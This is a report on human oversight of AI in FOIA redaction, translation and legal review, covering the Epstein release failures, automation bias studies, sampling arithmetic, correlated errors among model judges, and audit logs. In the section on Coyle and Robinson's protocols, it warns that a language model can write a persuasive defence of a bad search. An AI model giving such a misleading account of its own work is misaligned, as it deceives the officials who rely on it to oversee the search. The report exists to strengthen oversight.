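The law that ordered the release also required the department to redact victims' identities. In early January, its Criminal Division joined teams from the FBI and other offices that were already reviewing the files. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* (2026) reports that the division assigned 232 employees, each of whom had to review 1,000 pages a day. Working eight hours without a break, a reviewer would have about 29 seconds to read each page, work out whether anyone on it was a victim, and mark everything that could identify her.

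One of Bloomberg Law's anonymous sources said that more than two-thirds of the 232 missed the target. On 8 January the division passed 200,000 pages, or about 860 each if everyone was working. Its head praised the rising output but told staff to improve their individual numbers the following week. An internal email also said that reviewers kept raising issues they needed more concrete guidance on. A reviewer with a page target to meet has little reason to stop and ask about a name they don't recognise.

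The department published more than three million pages on 30 January. Two days later, the Wall Street Journal searched for the full names of 47 victims and found 43 of them unredacted, several more than 100 times. More than two dozen of the people exposed were minors when Epstein abused them. One email contained a list of victims for prosecutors to contact, which a reviewer could hardly have misunderstood. Ten of the names were blacked out, but one in the middle was left visible.

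Two of the victims' lawyers, Brad Edwards and Brittany Henderson, had given the department a list of 350 names on 4 December. They complained that it had not even run a basic keyword search for those names to check its redactions. The search box on the department's website turned up the exposed names of minors, so anyone with the list could have found them with a similar search before publication.

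A search would have found a full name in searchable text, however tired the reviewer was. Giving reviewers two minutes a page instead of 29 seconds would have helped less with a name they had no reason to recognise. A search wouldn't have found everything, though. WYSU's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* reports that the department told judges the following week that victims and their lawyers had since supplied more names and identifiers, such as nicknames and email addresses.

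Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) report in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that the department withdrew several thousand documents and media files and blamed "technical or human error." Each explanation fits some of the failures they describe. Readers could uncover some of the hidden text by double-clicking on it, which is a technical failure. Elsewhere, a name was redacted in one copy of a document and visible in another, perhaps because different people had reviewed the two copies. The lawyers rejected the department's explanation and told the court that no amount of incompetence could account for failures on this scale.

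Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the errors affected about 0.001% of the materials. If he meant pages, that would be 30 out of three million, which is hard to reconcile with names that each appeared more than 100 times. It is also the wrong measure, because a single unredacted page can expose a woman's name. The Journal checked 47 women and found that the department had failed to protect 43 of them.

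The department may also have withheld too much. In late February it was looking into whether it had improperly held back records, after news organisations noticed that summaries of several FBI interviews were missing (Tucker 2026, *Inconvenient fact about the Epstein files*).

### What helps reviewers catch more

Researchers have proposed many remedies for automation bias but tested fewer of them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which surveys earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly present remedies as recommendations or design principles rather than measuring how well the remedies work. Individual experiments provide some evidence, but it often conflicts.

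**Training** isn't enough on its own. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically, but bad advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The clinicians in Beijing had also seen examples of the AI's mistakes and been warned not to rely on it completely. Long experience protected Dratsch's radiologists better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong.

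Reviewers are less likely to over-rely on a machine if they make their own judgement before seeing its output, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did this for every question and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen the AI's answer first, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. The method suits redaction better than translation. A FOIA officer can decide whether a paragraph is exempt before seeing the software's suggestion, but a translator who translated every sentence first would have no use for the machine, so in translation the method only makes sense for a few critical passages.

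The work summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that **explanations** reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. That would explain some of the conflicting results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers, and few physicians can easily check an argument about a rare blood disease. By the same logic, the explanation "this is a phone number" should help a redaction reviewer, who can check it at a glance, while "this passage is deliberative" may only make a doubtful suggestion sound more authoritative.

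The experimental evidence for **workload limits** is weaker than one might expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This pattern came from a small set of cases, and the researchers could not test it statistically. Pace can still matter, because a reviewer with 29 seconds per page may not finish reading each one, even without automation bias.

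The work needed to make a correction may matter as much as the total workload. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more errors when rejecting a figure meant extra work. Many organisations set up their software this way, so that approving a suggestion takes one click but rejecting it requires a written reason. Asking for a reason in both cases, or in neither, would remove this incentive to approve.

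Warnings about particular answers look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians reviewed ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians without these aids, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the group saw both aids together, we can't tell from this trial which one helped.

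Software could also hide its least reliable suggestions, so that people judge those cases alone. The Beijing researchers estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated the figure from existing answers and didn't test the method on new readers. In another simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, showing every suggestion was better when the AI was better than the human, but hiding suggestions helped when the human was better. That is another reason to have a professional translate Somali instructions from scratch.

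Rare errors are especially hard to catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, and the arithmetic above shows how serious a problem those can be. The title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases "Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening". An office might still plant errors to measure its reviewers' performance, but it shouldn't count on them to make the reviewers more alert.

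Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones. The results are compatible because the tasks and payments differed. A bonus for overall accuracy is also a weak incentive when errors are rare, because a reviewer who approves all 10,000 items in the example above without reading them is right 98% of the time.

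## When can a sample or a second model replace a person reading everything?

A sample is enough when an organisation needs to know how well its process works and can tolerate the errors that nobody finds, but not when a single error could seriously harm someone. A second AI model is a weaker substitute for a reader than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers miss many errors too, and some critics conclude that governments should stop relying on human review as a safeguard.

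### One person's case and the whole collection

The ICO rejects ad hoc spot-checks because the decisions nobody checks have had no meaningful human involvement. American litigators routinely offer a random sample as evidence that their search was reasonable. The two positions are compatible because the ICO is concerned with each individual decision and the litigators with the search as a whole.

Suppose software decides 100,000 benefit claims, and officials check 300 of them at random and find no errors. That is good evidence that the software is usually right. But if it wrongly refused a woman whose claim wasn't among the 300, nobody has considered her case, and the accuracy of the other decisions doesn't help her. Data-protection law gives her rights as an individual, so the ICO has good reason to reject the sample. A plaintiff in a lawsuit, by contrast, is entitled only to a reasonable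 search of the other side's documents, which can miss some.

Reviewing an individual case and measuring how many errors remain overall are different tasks, and one can't replace the other. An official who tells the woman that the software is 99% accurate hasn't reviewed her claim. An agency that has had someone read every page still doesn't know how many errors remain, because reviewers may catch fewer than half of the errors. To estimate that number, it needs someone else to check a random sample of the reviewed pages.

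### What 300 clean pages prove

By the rule of three, 300 random pages without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The reason is that if 1% of the pages contained an error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The exact limit is the error rate *p* at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

- (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

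In a release of 100,000 pages, that still allows about 1,000 errors. There may be far fewer, or none, but the sample can't show that. It also can't show that any particular page among the 99,700 nobody read is free of errors.

| Random pages read, all clean | Errors that 100,000 pages could still contain (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 24 | about 11,700 |
| 300 | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | about 100 |
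| 26,000 | fewer than 10 |
| 95,000 | none |

In the last row, a random sample of 95,000 pages would miss a single bad page one time in 20. An agency that can't accept even one error therefore has to read almost everything.

These limits assume that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean pages rule out only error rates above about 2%. The agency must also set the sample size in advance. If 1% of the pages are wrong, a manager who draws ten separate samples of 300 has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample to show the auditors.

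An average can also hide errors that cluster. Suppose a hospital sends out 100,000 translated letters, 1,000 of them in Somali, and 920 of the Somali letters contain a dangerous error while all the others are perfect. The overall error rate is 0.92%, which is within the limit that an error-free sample of 300 would set. A random sample of 300 would contain only about three Somali letters, and about one such sample in 16 would contain no errors at all. The hospital therefore needs a separate sample for each language. For the same reason, reading 30 pages from each of ten files is much less informative than reading 300 pages drawn from across all the files.

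### Three documents

Whether an organisation can rely on a sample depends on how much harm one error does, whether anyone can undo it, whether it falls on an identifiable person, and whether errors cluster.

**Privileged emails** are the best candidates for sampling. A company that hands one over by mistake can often get it back without losing the privilege, although the opposing lawyers may already have read it. The mistake usually harms the company's position in the case. Errors are likely to cluster, because software that doesn't recognise an outside law firm may miss all of its emails, so the company's lawyers can search for the name and email domain of every lawyer involved, read the results, and sample the rest. If the case depends on a few memos about the company's own liability, they should read much more.

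A wrongly translated **consent form** may lead a patient to agree to an irreversible operation she would have refused. A qualified translator should therefore compare the whole form with the original, as the American health rule requires. Clustering saves work because the translator can check a standard form once and then check only what staff add to it. Sampling completed forms would still help to show whether staff are using the approved version.

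A witness's name needs the most protection, because exposing it could get her killed. Withdrawing the file may not help, because someone may already have copied it. The German broadcaster DW had copied more than 800,000 files from the Justice Department's online Epstein library by mid-February. In the six months after the release, it found dozens of files that could still identify survivors, witnesses, informants and others. An agency should search the whole release for the witness's name and have someone read every page that might identify her. If there are too many pages to read before the deadline, releasing them in instalments is safer than sampling them.

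### Reading the critical text and sampling the rest

Most organisations handle many kinds of documents, so it makes sense to read some in full and sample the rest. A hospital could have a translator read every consent form and dosage instruction, but only sample its newsletters. This relies on sorting the documents correctly, since the translator might never see a dosage instruction that appears in a newsletter. Whoever checks the sample should therefore look for critical text as well as errors.

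Samples in mixed designs are often too small. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a language model helping to build an answer key for data extracted from clinical-trial documents. Experts checked the 40 items on which the model was least confident and 24 others chosen at random. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 and on all 24 random ones, and the researchers estimated that the answer key was about as accurate as one that two people had produced independently by hand. That estimate may be right, but 24 items without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 12% in the unchecked items.

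### Sending the uncertain documents to a person

Software can also sort documents by its confidence rather than by their importance, and leave the uncertain ones to a person, as the State Department's model did with cables. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated this for privileged documents in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, using GPT-4o, an older model, and 5,000 synthetic documents.

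| Share of documents sent to attorneys | Privileged documents wrongly cleared, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| 12.4% | 51 |
| 23.7% | 32 |
| 47.9% | 17 |
| All | 4 |

Having attorneys read the most doubtful quarter of the documents prevented more than half of the errors, but it still let through eight times as many privileged documents as full manual review. Sinha and colleagues nonetheless call the risk "comparable" to that of full manual review, and report that this setting saves 76% of attorney hours. When attorneys read twice as many documents, they still left four times as many errors as when they read them all.

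Part of the problem is how the software measures uncertainty. In this simulation, the model classified each document ten times, and the software counted the document as uncertain if the answers varied. If the model made the same mistake all ten times, the software counted the document as certain. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different confidence measure, tested on financial questions. Reviewing the least confident half of the answers would have caught 83% of the errors, but 27 of the 571 answers that the software labelled reliable were wrong.

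Newer models still give high confidence to many of their wrong answers. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better, and found that GPT-6 Astra gave 25% to 41% of its wrong verdicts a confidence of 90% or more. Confidence scores can still save money, because when a much cheaper model kept its high-confidence verdicts and passed the rest to GPT-6, the pair scored 0.9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. The method worked less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, which suggests it may miss fluent mistranslations.

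The cost of an error should affect the threshold too. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) and *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) both weigh the expected cost of a mistake against the cost of having a person look. Suppose that a review costs $5 and the reviewer always catches the error:

- a newsletter error costs $50, so review pays if the chance of an error is above 5 / 50 = 1 in 10
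- a leaked legal memo costs $50,000, so review pays if the chance is above 5 / 50,000 = 1 in 10,000

If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the thresholds double. A confidence score may well be good enough to find newsletters with a one-in-ten chance of an error. Showing that it can reliably pick out memos with a chance below one in 10,000 would take an enormous amount of testing, so in practice lawyers who follow the formula often have to read every memo. The formula also requires someone to put a price on an error, which is reasonable for a newsletter but not when the error could get a witness killed.

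An organisation can't fix a poor score by moving the threshold. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) explains that a score can be accurate on average and still fail to separate out the answers where errors would do serious harm. If a privileged memo and a lunch invitation both score 0.95, any threshold will accept both or reject both. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a stronger method, which guarantees a chosen level of agreement with human judges, such as 80%. But the guarantee covers the accepted answers as a group, so it doesn't identify which of them are wrong, and the human judges may be wrong as well.

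### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A second model can check documents continuously without getting bored, and some evidence suggests that models can check well. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) compared AI and human moderators in two policy areas, scoring them on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three models scored within 1.8 points of a single trained reviewer in one area and within 0.6 in the other. A majority vote of three people beat the single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points, respectively.

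A second model is useful as a checker only if it gets right what the first model got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer therefore can't assume that models from different companies make independent errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it marked as correct the errors it would have made itself.

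In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. This task is closer to document review, since comparing a translation with its source also means asking whether two texts say the same thing. The nine models provided only about as much information as two independent ones because they shared errors. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some items were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes one that a minority of the 100 human annotators had chosen.

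Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger overlap among more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 that they always coincided). If two such models each got eight items in 100 wrong, both would be wrong on about five of the same items, compared with fewer than one if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore disagree with only about three of the first one's eight mistakes.

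People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting differs greatly from redaction, but this is a reason to expect a human second reader to catch more of what the first model missed than another model would.

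Choosing a very different second model helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were much less accurate on that test, and a majority vote of both kinds was right slightly less often (91.5%) than a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%). On a second test, about safety, the mixed group did better than those three (71.3% against 68.0%). A weak checker would also send people many correct documents to review. Hossain and colleagues recommend first measuring how much the models' errors overlap on a small set of examples whose answers people have verified.

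Giving the checker information that the first model didn't have seems more promising. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the problem that several models can all approve the same false claim by checking the riskiest approvals against source documents. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the vote was split four to three. Checking only close votes reduces the work, but it would miss errors on which all the judges agree.

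Sometimes the best checker is a simple lookup or keyword search. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested how well models given a registry could tell whether clauses were up to date. They did no better than a simple lookup in the same registry, even after the researchers had damaged the registry. The test used only 14 clauses, but the result fits the Epstein release, where a keyword search for the lawyers' 350 names would have found many of the errors.

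Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that an accountable person who approves work because an unverified AI checker has passed it is certifying something nobody reviewed. That is true of an unverified checker, but an office can verify one by planting errors and counting how many it finds. The count measures how well the checker works in general, not whether it missed an error in a particular document. For a consent form or a witness's name, someone still has to read the document.

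### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. The task is also odd because agencies adopt algorithms expecting them to outperform people, then ask the same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

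If this is right, requiring a reviewer can do harm. An agency that would never let a faulty tool make decisions alone may feel safe using it because a person signs off. When the tool fails, the agency can blame that person. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom the police arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for its use.

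*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did worse on tasks that involved making decisions but better on tasks that involved creating something. This might mean that combining people and AI works better for post-editing translations than for redaction, although a team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone.

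Naito adds that review becomes a formality when the work exceeds the time available, and that hiring rarely solves this for long. If FOIA requests kept growing at 13.7% a year, doubling the capacity to review them would be enough for only about five years. More accurate software may not solve the problem either. If the error rate halves while the number of documents triples, the number of errors still rises by 50%.

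Green wants to move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show by experiment that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. For redaction software, the agency might have to publish how many planted names its officers caught in a trial. The White House memorandum requires testing and an impact assessment for high-impact AI, but not public approval.

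### What people are still needed for

Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions that a judge can't look up the answer to, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A translator can compare "Do not stop taking warfarin" with the Spanish and prove that the engine got it wrong, so a qualified reviewer with enough time has a much better chance of catching errors. Green's argument applies more strongly to deciding whether releasing an official's advice would harm future discussions, because that is also a prediction.

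But that decision is also one of the best reasons to keep a person. FOIA requires the agency to judge whether harm is foreseeable, and reasonable officials may disagree. Agreement between two models doesn't settle the matter, because someone has to give reasons that a requester can challenge on appeal. Green accepts much of this. He would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people, and he doesn't want governments simply to remove human oversight. He would rely mainly on algorithms only when they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, as with finding Social Security numbers in a standard form.

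People also have to put things right when the system fails. If a patient receives the wrong instructions, someone needs to reach her, correct the page and find out who else received it. A model could draft the apology, but it can't pay compensation or be disciplined for the error. People can do this work without having read every page beforehand, so redress and per-item review are separate safeguards, and an agency may need both.

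An agency can also hold someone other than the reviewer accountable. If it gives its staff 29 seconds to read each page, the official who set that target had more control over the leaks than the person who missed a name. Making that official sign for the release would address Green's complaint about blame better than adding another reviewer would.

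## What does meaningful review look like in practice, and what records prove it?

Meaningful review takes a qualified person who has the original text, enough time and the power to change the result. To prove it happened, an office needs a log that records the AI's output next to the reviewer's changes, and a separate test of how many errors the reviewer catches.

### One request, reviewed badly

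Suppose a reporter uses FOIA to ask a federal product-safety agency for its records on a scooter battery that catches fire. The agency has 12,000 emails and attachments from the relevant period, including 320 letters in Vietnamese from people at the factory. One is from Hạnh, a quality inspector, who wrote in confidence, "Pin chưa được kiểm tra trước khi xuất xưởng" ("The batteries had not been tested before they left the factory").

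The search software returns 900 documents, and an officer accepts the result. The software was trained mostly on English examples, so it has returned only 20 of the Vietnamese letters, including Hạnh's. The translation engine misses "chưa" ("not yet") and produces "The batteries were tested before leaving the factory." The officer doesn't read Vietnamese and notices nothing odd.

The redaction software marks the phone numbers in the letter but leaves the writer's name and job visible, as it does in ordinary business letters. The officer would have objected if she had known that Hạnh was an informant, but the English text looks like a routine assurance from an employee. She approves the suggestions, and the agency releases the letter in both languages. The factory's owner can now see who complained, and the reporter has an English version that reverses the complaint.

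The officer approved the work three times, and each mistake made the next one harder to notice.

### The same request, reviewed properly

The table sets out both versions of the review. The time allowances are invented and don't come from any standard.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | Time | What the reviewer may change | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, nominal | The number of documents returned | 10 minutes in all | The cut-off score | FOIA officer |
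| Search, substantive | The returned documents and samples of the discard set in each language | 1 minute per English document, 3 per Vietnamese letter | Any label, the instructions and the cut-off | FOIA officer and a Vietnamese-speaking analyst |
| Translation, nominal | The English output | 1 minute per letter | The English wording | FOIA officer |
| Translation, substantive | The original next to the output | 20 minutes per letter | Anything, including throwing the draft away | Qualified translator |
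| Redaction, nominal | A list of suggested redactions | 3 seconds each | Can reject suggestions but not add any | FOIA officer |
| Redaction, substantive | Every page in full, with originals next to translations and a list of people to protect | 2 minutes per page | Can add, remove or relabel any redaction | FOIA officer for the pages, head of the office for the release |

In the substantive version, the officer and the analyst read the 900 returned documents and find 700 relevant ones, 685 in English and 15 in Vietnamese. The officer then reads a random 600 of the 10,800 discarded English documents and finds three that are relevant. The analyst reads a random 50 of the 300 discarded Vietnamese letters and finds 20 that are relevant. That is far too many for the search to have missed, so she reads the other 250 and finds 98 more.

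- English recall = 685 / (685 + an estimated 54 missed) = about 93%
- Vietnamese recall = 15 / (15 + 118) = about 11%

The English figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 81% to 98%, because it is based on three documents. The officer decides that the estimate is good enough for the request and records it. She adds the 118 Vietnamese letters to the release by hand.

A translator now compares all 133 relevant letters with their English versions. She restores the missing "not" in Hạnh's letter and notices that Hạnh is reporting her employer. She tells the FOIA officer, who withholds Hạnh's name and job under the exemption for confidential sources. The officer has to do this in both the Vietnamese original and the translation, and also searches the whole release for "Hanh", because colleagues writing in English often leave out the accents.

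In one internal email, an engineer recommends a product recall, and the officer can't tell whether the agency had already decided on one. She sends the email to a lawyer, who finds out. A colleague who made none of the redactions opens the finished files and looks for the names that should be missing. The head of the office then signs a statement that gives the estimated share of relevant documents the search found and says which documents people read and which they only sampled.

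### What the reviewers needed

The framework that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026 helps to explain why the first review failed. It came out of a seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, which brought together researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. Monitoring depends on three conditions:

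1. The relevant information is available to the overseer.
2. The overseer notices it.
3. The overseer interprets it correctly.

To intervene, the overseer must also be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so. A suitable intervention must also be feasible at that moment.

The officer who approved Hạnh's letter didn't meet the first condition. She couldn't have seen from her screen that a word was missing, so a course on automation bias wouldn't have helped. Giving her the Vietnamese original wouldn't have helped either, because she couldn't have understood it. An office that fixes only one of these problems may spend money without catching any more errors.

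A reviewer's willingness to override the software is easy to overlook. An officer may have the authority to reject its suggestions but know that her manager counts the pages she finishes each day. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. In an older text, the ICO tells organisations to give reviewers appropriate authority, incentives and support to override a system. In the scooter case, this could mean that a page sent to the lawyer counts as finished that day, and that the officer's appraisal doesn't suffer if the lawyer decides her question was unnecessary.

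The framework also separates three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, the translator corrects Hạnh's letter before anyone releases it. In the systemic layer, someone looks at many corrections together. If the translator has restored "chưa" in 30 letters, the person who runs the translation engine should change the engine or stop using it for Vietnamese. In the compliance layer, someone checks that the office follows the law and its own rules. One person may work in more than one layer, but a translator who finds a pattern needs to know whom to tell.

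The office could decide in advance to escalate certain cases to a second person every time. These might include a possible informant, a sentence the translator can't resolve, or advice whose release might do harm. The second person must receive the page itself, and the document should stay unreleased until she answers. Otherwise a busy lawyer could approve its release just by ignoring the question.

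Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template in which an organisation writes down each layer's tasks, people, tools and powers. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. Similarly, the translator and the officer here could each assume that protecting the names in the Vietnamese letters is the other's job. To fill in the template, the office would have to assign that job to one of them.

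Those trials are weak evidence that the framework improves oversight. The people who wrote the framework filled in the templates themselves, and nobody measured whether reviewers then caught more errors. None of the four cases involved translation or public records. Filling in the template is still an easy way to find gaps before a real request arrives.

Even a good review will miss some mistakes, so the office has to decide beforehand who corrects them. If Hạnh's name gets out, that person should be able to take the file down the same day without waiting for a committee. Someone must warn Hạnh, ask the reporter not to publish the name, and search earlier releases for it. The reporter also needs a corrected translation.

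The requester can also help before the final release. Baron and Wilczek imagine an AI system that sends requesters samples of the records and an explanation of what it withheld, so that they can object while the work is under way. An officer could do this today by email. For example, a reporter who knows that factory workers wrote to the agency would probably ask why a sample contained so few of their letters.

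### What to put in the log

For each item, the log should record enough for someone else to repeat the check. The entry for the translation of Hạnh's letter might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI output | "The batteries were tested before leaving the factory." (full text attached) |
| System and version | Translation engine 4.2, with the agency's glossary of 3 March |
| Reviewer | L. Pham, qualified Vietnamese translator |
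| Source consulted | Vietnamese original, both pages |
| Change | "were tested" to "had not been tested" |
| Reason | Engine omitted "chưa" (not yet), which reversed the meaning |
| Time | Opened 10:04, approved 10:27, 12 May |
| Coverage | Read in full |
| Escalated to | FOIA officer, because the writer may be a confidential source |

Some systems don't keep the first of these fields. Axon sells Draft One, software that writes police reports from body-camera recordings. The company says the software logs when it generated a draft and when the officer signed off, "without storing the draft itself." The digital-rights group EFF objects that nobody can then tell which parts of a report the officer wrote. Nor can anyone tell whether a made-up detail came from the software or the officer, or whether officers edit the drafts carefully or simply approve them. Similarly, if the agency in the scooter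 case kept only the final translations, it couldn't show that the translator had corrected anything.

The model version matters because an office may test one model and use another. Its contract may need to require the supplier to report every change. Punzi and colleagues list record-keeping (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) as separate requirements of the EU's AI Act. Even detailed system records may contain nothing about the reviewer's actions.

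The coverage field prevents an office from claiming too much. In the scooter case, people never opened 10,200 of the discarded English documents. The log should list them as "not read" and refer to the sample of 600. That entry is acceptable because the sample was a reasonable check, but nobody should later describe the whole collection as reviewed.

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log what reviewers did to challenge or override a system and what they considered in reaching their final decision. Organisations should also have a way to review decisions again, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer." With a proper log, an organisation could find every page that a careless reviewer had approved and give those pages to someone else.

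It helps to record why each translation received the check it did. Dynamic Language, a translation company, recommends keeping each file's risk category, the route it took and the name of the linguist who worked on it. It warns that an auditor can't distinguish an undocumented check from one that never happened. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but the advice is sensible. The file should show, for example, why only one linguist read Hạnh's letter.

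The reason is the hardest field in the log to fill in honestly. Foster (2026), in *The Agency Obligation to Explain Redactions*, writes that agencies routinely explain redactions with boilerplate, but should say enough for a reasonable requester to evaluate the claim. Foster doubts that agencies will change, partly because courts lack the authority to force better explanations at that stage. A log that offers "deliberative" in a drop-down menu would make boilerplate easier. For the engineer's email, a useful reason would be "Recommends a recall before the agency had decided on one; engineers may stop giving frank advice if we release it while the case is open." The agency can put more detail in the log than in its letter to the reporter, since a full explanation of why it withheld Hạnh's name might identify her.

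### Coyle and Robinson's protocols

In Washington in March 2026, Erin Coyle of Arizona State University and Eric Robinson of the University of South Carolina presented their proposed protocols for using AI on FOIA requests. The full paper was due in the *Journal of Civic Information* in the autumn, according to the University of South Carolina's *AI and FOIA focus of CIC award-winning faculty research*.

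Coyle and Robinson would have the AI system produce much of the record. For each search, it would list the terms it used, every records system it searched and how many records it found. It would redact a new copy of each document and leave the original intact. It would also produce a Vaughn index, the list that agencies usually prepare in FOIA lawsuits to match each withheld passage with an exemption. People would monitor the searches and be able to check the automated work and correct errors. The agency would keep training the system as courts issue new decisions.

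These records are useful, particularly to a judge deciding whether the agency's search was adequate. But a list of terms and systems might not reveal that the software had missed most of the Vietnamese letters. The agency would also need to break the results down by language and sample what the software discarded.

The protocols also call for the AI to write a narrative explaining why its search was reasonable. This is the least convincing part, because a language model can write a persuasive defence of a bad search. An official should compare the narrative with the sample results before signing it. Coyle and Robinson consider human oversight essential, but most of the records they specify describe the AI's work. An agency could keep them all and still not know whether a reviewer had only glanced at a translation, as the officer did with Hạnh's letter, or had corrected it, as the translator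 did.

Outsiders may also need access to some of this information. Ronald Capaldi, whose research the Brechner Center's *Study* summarises, wants audits of the algorithms that agencies use for FOIA and a public explanation of how they use them. He also wants FOIA's trade-secret exemption clarified so that agencies can't use it to hide procedures their contractors developed.

### Why the override rate proves little

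Once an office keeps a log, it can easily calculate how often reviewers change the AI's output. Managers may take this override rate as a measure of oversight, but it depends on several things at once:

override rate = (AI's error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of correct items × share of these wrongly changed)

Suppose that two offices each process 10,000 suggested redactions, and that neither changes any correct ones.

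| Office | AI's errors | Reviewer catches | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewer | 50 | 100% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 500 | 10% | 0.5% | 450 |

Both logs show 50 changes, so a regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell which office was about to release 450 errors. A high override rate doesn't prove that the review was effective either, because it includes changes that were wrong.

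The rate at which officers change the AI's suggestions is more useful for comparisons. If an office assigns similar pages at random to four officers, and three of them change about 4% of the suggestions while the fourth changes 0.2%, the AI's accuracy can't explain the difference. The fourth officer may be inattentive, or the other three may be too quick to withhold. To find out, somebody has to reread some of the same pages without knowing what each officer decided. A sudden fall in the rate is also worth checking, especially if it follows a new daily target rather than a new version of the software.

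### Planting errors to measure what reviewers miss

An office can measure the share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known mistakes in her queue. The ICO suggests a similar test as an option: "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

Suppose that a colleague plants 50 seeded errors in the scooter files. The reviewer catches 35 of them, along with 28 real errors.

- share of seeded errors caught = 35 / 50 = 70%
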